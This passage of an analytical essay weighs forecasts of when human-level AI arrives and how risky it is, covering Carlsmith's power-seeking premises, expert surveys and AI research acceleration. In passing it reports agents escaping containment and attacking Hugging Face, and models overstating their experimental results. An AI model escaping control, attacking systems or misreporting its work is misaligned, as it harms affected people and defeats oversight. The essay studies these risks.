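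There are limits to how much an extra decade would help. Bengio recalled in August 2023 that when he still expected human-level AI to be distant and unfamiliar, he thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for it. If it arrives soon and resembles today's systems, safety researchers can at least study something similar beforehand. How prepared people are also depends on how quickly AI improves. Bengio writes in the FAQ that people have a chance to adapt if AI's intelligence grows slowly enough. They might be less prepared for a sudden jump in 2060 than for gradual progress that reaches the same level in 2035.

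### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, who also wrote the report on the brain's computing power, made a similar calculation with more steps and a much longer window. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he has in mind make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. They may fall short of human-level AI, since they need to excel at only some of these tasks. He gives each premise of his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

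| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
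| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The arrival date matters much less in Carlsmith's estimate than in Bengio's poll. If Carlsmith had been certain of the first premise, his total would have risen only from about 5% to about 8%. The main reason is the long window, which runs to 2070. Even Bengio's old range, counted from 2021, implies a 57% chance that superhuman AI arrives by then, so an earlier date can't raise that probability very much.

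In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the separate premises. Since certainty about the first premise would give only 8%, he had probably become more worried about some of the others too.

Carlsmith's 5% is lower than the 19% in the example partly because he counts fewer kinds of catastrophe. He leaves out those in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, which are the subject of Bengio's statement B. He also counts only the permanent loss of power by nearly everyone, whereas Bengio includes severe damage to human rights and democracy. The number of premises may also matter. Carlsmith warns that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each additional premise tends to lower the total. He also notes that catastrophe could occur even if one of his premises were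 false.

Using few steps can make the estimate too high. Bengio's statement C covers most of what Carlsmith splits into his second, third and fourth premises: whether people want AI systems that plan, whether alignment is hard, and whether dangerous systems end up in use. Carlsmith's figures for these three multiply to 21%, while someone who judges C as a whole might easily choose 50%. Neither method is very precise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varies between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

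Preparation matters most for Carlsmith's fifth premise. He expects that AI systems which steal money or seize infrastructure would provoke product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power. These corrections take time. If AI development is increasingly automated and capabilities rise very fast, people will have less experience of small failures before they face a large one. A developer only a few months ahead of its rivals could also have a much larger advantage over them.

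In a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith notes that someone whose probabilities are consistent should never see more than a 10% chance that their probability for an event will later be ten times as high. By the same rule, someone who held the old estimate of 0.04% should have seen at most about one chance in 450 of ever reaching 19%. Bengio's evidence in early 2023 was surprising, but probably not that surprising. More likely, he had never carefully weighed the early end of his old range, or the lognormal curve gives it too little probability.

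Carlsmith adds that people can reasonably expect to become more worried before they find out whether they are safe. Someone who accepts the 19% estimate thinks there is a 50% chance that a midsize company will be able to afford superhuman AI by mid-2033. If that happens, their estimate should double to 37.5%, even if they learn nothing new about how people will use the AI or whether the defenses will work.

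## How far the dates can be trusted at the end of 2026

All of these risk estimates start from a date, and people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since 1950, without much success. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Two experts often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was about twenty years ahead, and 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert fell between 16 and 25 years ahead. A date in that range is near enough to make the work sound important, but the forecaster is unlikely to be held to it because it is so far away.

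Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' dates looked like non-experts', came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the column they had read as "expert" recorded how each prediction was made. As a result, some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The numbers are small, but the tendency to predict AI in about twenty years seems to be real, and strongest among people who have committed their careers to AGI.

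By Armstrong's method, the 5 to 20 years that Bengio and Hinton gave in 2023 counts as a prediction of 12 years, which falls inside the popular band. This is only weak evidence against them, because if AI arrives, somebody will have correctly predicted it 12 years ahead. A better reason for doubt is that nobody can practice predicting AGI. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts AGI within twenty years may never make another such forecast knowing how the first turned out.

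Forecasters have not always been too hopeful. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the AI researcher Donald Michie polled people at a London lecture series in 1972, and most expected human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more. They were right, because nobody had built it by 2022.

### Hinton's radiologists and Huang's charge

Hinton made his most famous bad forecast in 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The web page *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this forecast as missed. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis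 of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Neural networks did become good at spotting particular diseases in scans. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and talk to other doctors. Hinton treated one task as the whole job. Anyone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive from the test scores of current systems could be making the same mistake on a larger scale.

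AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026. Four had missed because the predicted events had not happened by the date given. One of the four was Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is weak evidence about forecasters in general, since the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton on Ezra Klein's podcast that "all of his predictions have been wrong" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang also complained that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in the Guardian the next month that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. He added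 that AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves had sounded like science fiction a few years before, "and it's all happened".

Huang's charge is wrong as stated. Hinton predicted for decades that neural networks would work, while most AI researchers ignored them, and Nvidia made much of its fortune because he was right. His dates for AI smarter than people cannot have failed yet, since the earliest is 2028. But Hinton's answer defends only his probability of extinction. His range of 5 to 20 years is a specific prediction, as was his prediction about radiologists. The bus example explains why a 10% risk would be worth acting on, but it doesn't support the 10% estimate itself, which Huang was disputing.

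### Forecasts that came out too late

Bengio and Hinton erred most in the other direction, with the long estimates they dropped after ChatGPT came out. Bengio told the Senate that ChatGPT's abilities had caught "many experts like myself off-guard", and that AI had repeatedly outpaced expectations in the previous decade.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a more extreme case in *On being wrong about AI*. In 2009 he had said that superhuman AI might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away, which he thought of as an admission of ignorance. He writes that in practice he had put the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change, and he warns others never to use "radical ignorance as an excuse" for assuming that things will stay as they are. He still doesn't know of any principle by which he could have foreseen what happened. Ignorance about AI doesn't justify a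 late date any more than an early one.

Most recent forecasts have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have been quite accurate.

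Todd argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some incentive to find that others were too cautious. But he also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI had already solved 94% by September 2026. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

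Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecasts in its survey for 2025 were about right on AI's test scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. The median respondent expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected this by 2030 did no better on the one-year questions than those who expected it later. Good short-term forecasts are therefore weak evidence for anybody's arrival date, because two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how close those scores are to human-level intelligence.

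### What the surveys give

Averaging over many experts should cancel out some individual errors. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, and the average of these curves reached 50% in 2047. In 2022 that date had been 2060, only one year different from the 2016 result. So the researchers as a group changed their minds at about the same time as Bengio and Hinton, but gave a much later date.

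The wording of the questions greatly affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the event was within periods such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Both questions should produce the same curve, but answers to the first put the 50% date 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the width of Bengio's range. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

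Other respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50% date for being able to automate every occupation was 2116. That is 69 years later than the date for tasks, even though occupations are made up of tasks and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would seem able to automate every occupation. These respondents had first considered particular workers, such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. They may also have pictured employers replacing people, although the question was only about what machines could do.

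A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), describes a worse case. In a 2023 survey, people gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given some everyday risks for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

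The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts from April and May 2026, which are no earlier than those in the 2023 survey. Under the panel's demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

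The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. They left a 20% chance that it won't, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057. Their chance of AGI by 2043, the last year of Bengio's 95% confidence range from 2023, is a little over a quarter. Part of the gap between their forecast and Bengio's comes from his definition, which is much easier to meet.

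The panel's forecasts have also been too slow where they can be checked. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. An OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

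In spring 2026 the median forecast among the panel's experts was that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete 80% of software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

Some specialists now give dates much earlier than Bengio's or Hinton's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI will probably be able to replace all of a company's AI researchers in 2027. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI could also arrive in 2027.

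| Who | When asked | What would arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Fall 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | Fall 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Respondents to the AI Futures Project survey | For 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | Median of 2030 |
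| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at nearly all desk work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% before 2028 |

The experts on the panel know a lot about AI, but have underestimated it. The forecasters with the earliest dates follow AI more closely than almost anyone, but they chose to work on it because they expected it to matter soon. Bengio's and Hinton's ranges fall between the dates given by these two groups. The disagreement between the groups is a good reason to keep a wide range, but it doesn't support Bengio's confidence of 95%.

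### LeCun's dissent

LeCun agrees with his two fellow laureates that machines will one day surpass people, but disagrees about which machines will do so and whether people should fear them. He thinks LLMs will not surpass people, because text contains too little information about how the physical world works. He thinks an AI system needs a world model that predicts what would follow from each action it might take, and that it should plan by comparing these predictions. In January 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that LLMs can't truly reason or plan because they have no such model. By then he had left Meta to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build one.

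Bengio told senators in July 2023 that LeCun shared his estimate that human-level AI was "a few years to a couple of decades" away. LeCun's statements support only the later part of that range. In a March 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said it would take "at least a decade, probably much more". That October he told an audience that it would take years to get everything working, "if not a decade". This is closer to Bengio's estimate but still doesn't make a few years sound likely, so Bengio seems to have overstated their agreement about the early end of the range.

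More recently, LeCun told Time that AI "almost always takes longer" than people predict, according to the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*. This is true of Hinton's prediction about radiologists and of many earlier promises, but it poorly describes mathematics since 2024, where AI progress came decades earlier than experts had predicted.

LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't include a wish to dominate, and that engineers will choose the goals of AI systems and can build in limits the systems must respect. He defended this view against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Bengio agrees that intelligence alone doesn't give a system harmful goals, so they disagree about whether engineers will manage to choose good ones. The agents that escaped their containment in summer 2026 suggest that engineers haven't yet learned how. LeCun could reply that those agents were built on LLMs, which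 he considers hard to control, and that a system designed around explicit goals would be safer. But that would be reassuring only if companies switched before LLMs became dangerous.

### What AI can do

Researchers can also try to measure how far AI is from human level, instead of asking experts. Dan Hendrycks, Bengio and others proposed a way to do this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten abilities from a well-established theory of human intelligence, adapted psychological tests designed for people, and gave each ability 10% of the total score. A system that scored 100% would be AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%.

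| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

The score rose 30 points between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5, about two and a half years later. At that rate it would reach 100% in early 2029, but only if AI also improves at the abilities that have not improved so far. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing or retrieving long-term memories, and if AI never learns to store them, the total can't pass 90% however good the rest becomes.

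The equal weights are open to the same objection. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next is generally intelligent, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the use of a simple average because it lets strength in one ability make up for a gap in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both models zero. That seems too harsh on GPT-5, which is useful for many things, but it shows how much the 57% depends on how the scores are combined.

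*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the score also leaves out autonomous agency, which an AI must have to be rogue in Bengio's sense. A system could score 100% and only answer questions. It could also score far lower and still break into computers without anyone's permission, as agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in summer 2026.

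AI's abilities in mathematics have gone well beyond what these tests measure. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, so the 372 are roughly one in eleven of those it was given.

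In November, AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and the most famous open problem in mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem in 2012 to illustrate why it is hard to predict when AI will arrive. They argued that people are good at estimating how long hard work will take but bad at estimating when someone will have an insight. They added that AI is even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, while nobody knows what insights AI still needs.

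### Whether AI can find what AI lacks

This distinction matters for the dates because, if AI can supply the missing insights, human-level AI may arrive without a person having them first. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, examined AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 with access to its internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

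This speed-up could bring forward the far end of Bengio's range, mid-2043, which was about sixteen and a half years away in December 2026. If the remaining work would have taken that long at the old speed, and all of it now went twice as fast, it would be finished in early 2035. At 1.3 times the old speed it would take until 2039, and at three times until mid-2032. But METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, and the remaining work may not be of that kind. Outsiders also can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic had METR's most informative evidence largely removed from the published report.

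Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward mainly because of this estimate. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. They are right to take the surprise seriously, but a model that has just missed by this much is a weak basis for a forecast as precise as 2027. They also say they couldn't confidently explain why it had failed.

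OpenAI gave more detail about its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Its staff gave agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A researcher with such agents can get a lot more done, but still has to decide what is worth doing and deal with the failures.

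Epoch AI tested the harder part, coming up with a new idea, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, and they had already seen the human method.

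One test of one method can't show that AI is unable to do original research, particularly when models improve every few months. Still, the result contrasts sharply with AI's successes in mathematics. A computer can often check a proof, but a new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one, and each large experiment takes time and money. The missing ideas for human-level AI are more likely to resemble training methods than proofs, so the successes in mathematics probably make AI look closer to improving itself than it is.

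### The abilities that Bengio found missing

In 2023 Bengio listed reasoning, modeling the world, understanding cause and effect, and estimating uncertainty among the abilities AI still lacked. AI can now reason, since a system that makes progress on hundreds of open problems meets any standard Bengio could have had in mind. LeCun's claim that LLMs can't reason is now hard to defend unless he means reasoning about the physical world.

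AI can now partly model the world and understand cause and effect. An agent that finds its way out of a restricted computer system has to predict what its commands will do, so it must have a usable model of that system. AI is less advanced in the physical world. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house ten years before one could solve a Millennium Prize Problem, but the mathematics came first.

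Estimating uncertainty is the weakest of the four. Some models have learned to decline a question when they don't know the answer, but others still guess more often than not. The models in Epoch AI's test misjudged their own experiments. That is a serious fault in a researcher, because wrongly believing an experiment succeeded can waste months of work.

Because of these results, the feasibility premise no longer depends on the brain for mathematics, programming and hacking. In 2023 Bengio needed the brain to show that matter could do things no computer had yet done, but computers now do all three at a price companies are willing to pay. The same results count against Penrose's broader claim that understanding mathematics is beyond computation. They don't refute his argument from Gödel's theorem, since a computer can in principle find any proof that follows from fixed axioms, but he would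 now have to explain how a machine without understanding proved what generations of mathematicians could not.

Bengio's concession that AI can be dangerous without being completely general therefore matters more than it did when he made it. If a few skills such as hacking and persuasion are enough, people can judge how close the danger is by testing AI systems, and a skeptic about brains and computers has very little left to object to. But his original argument requires a computer that *learns* as well as a person, and the systems of 2026 still need far more text than any child hears. They have performed best on problems that somebody else had already stated. The human brain is still the only known example of something that can learn a language from a few million words, or work out over years which questions are worth asking.
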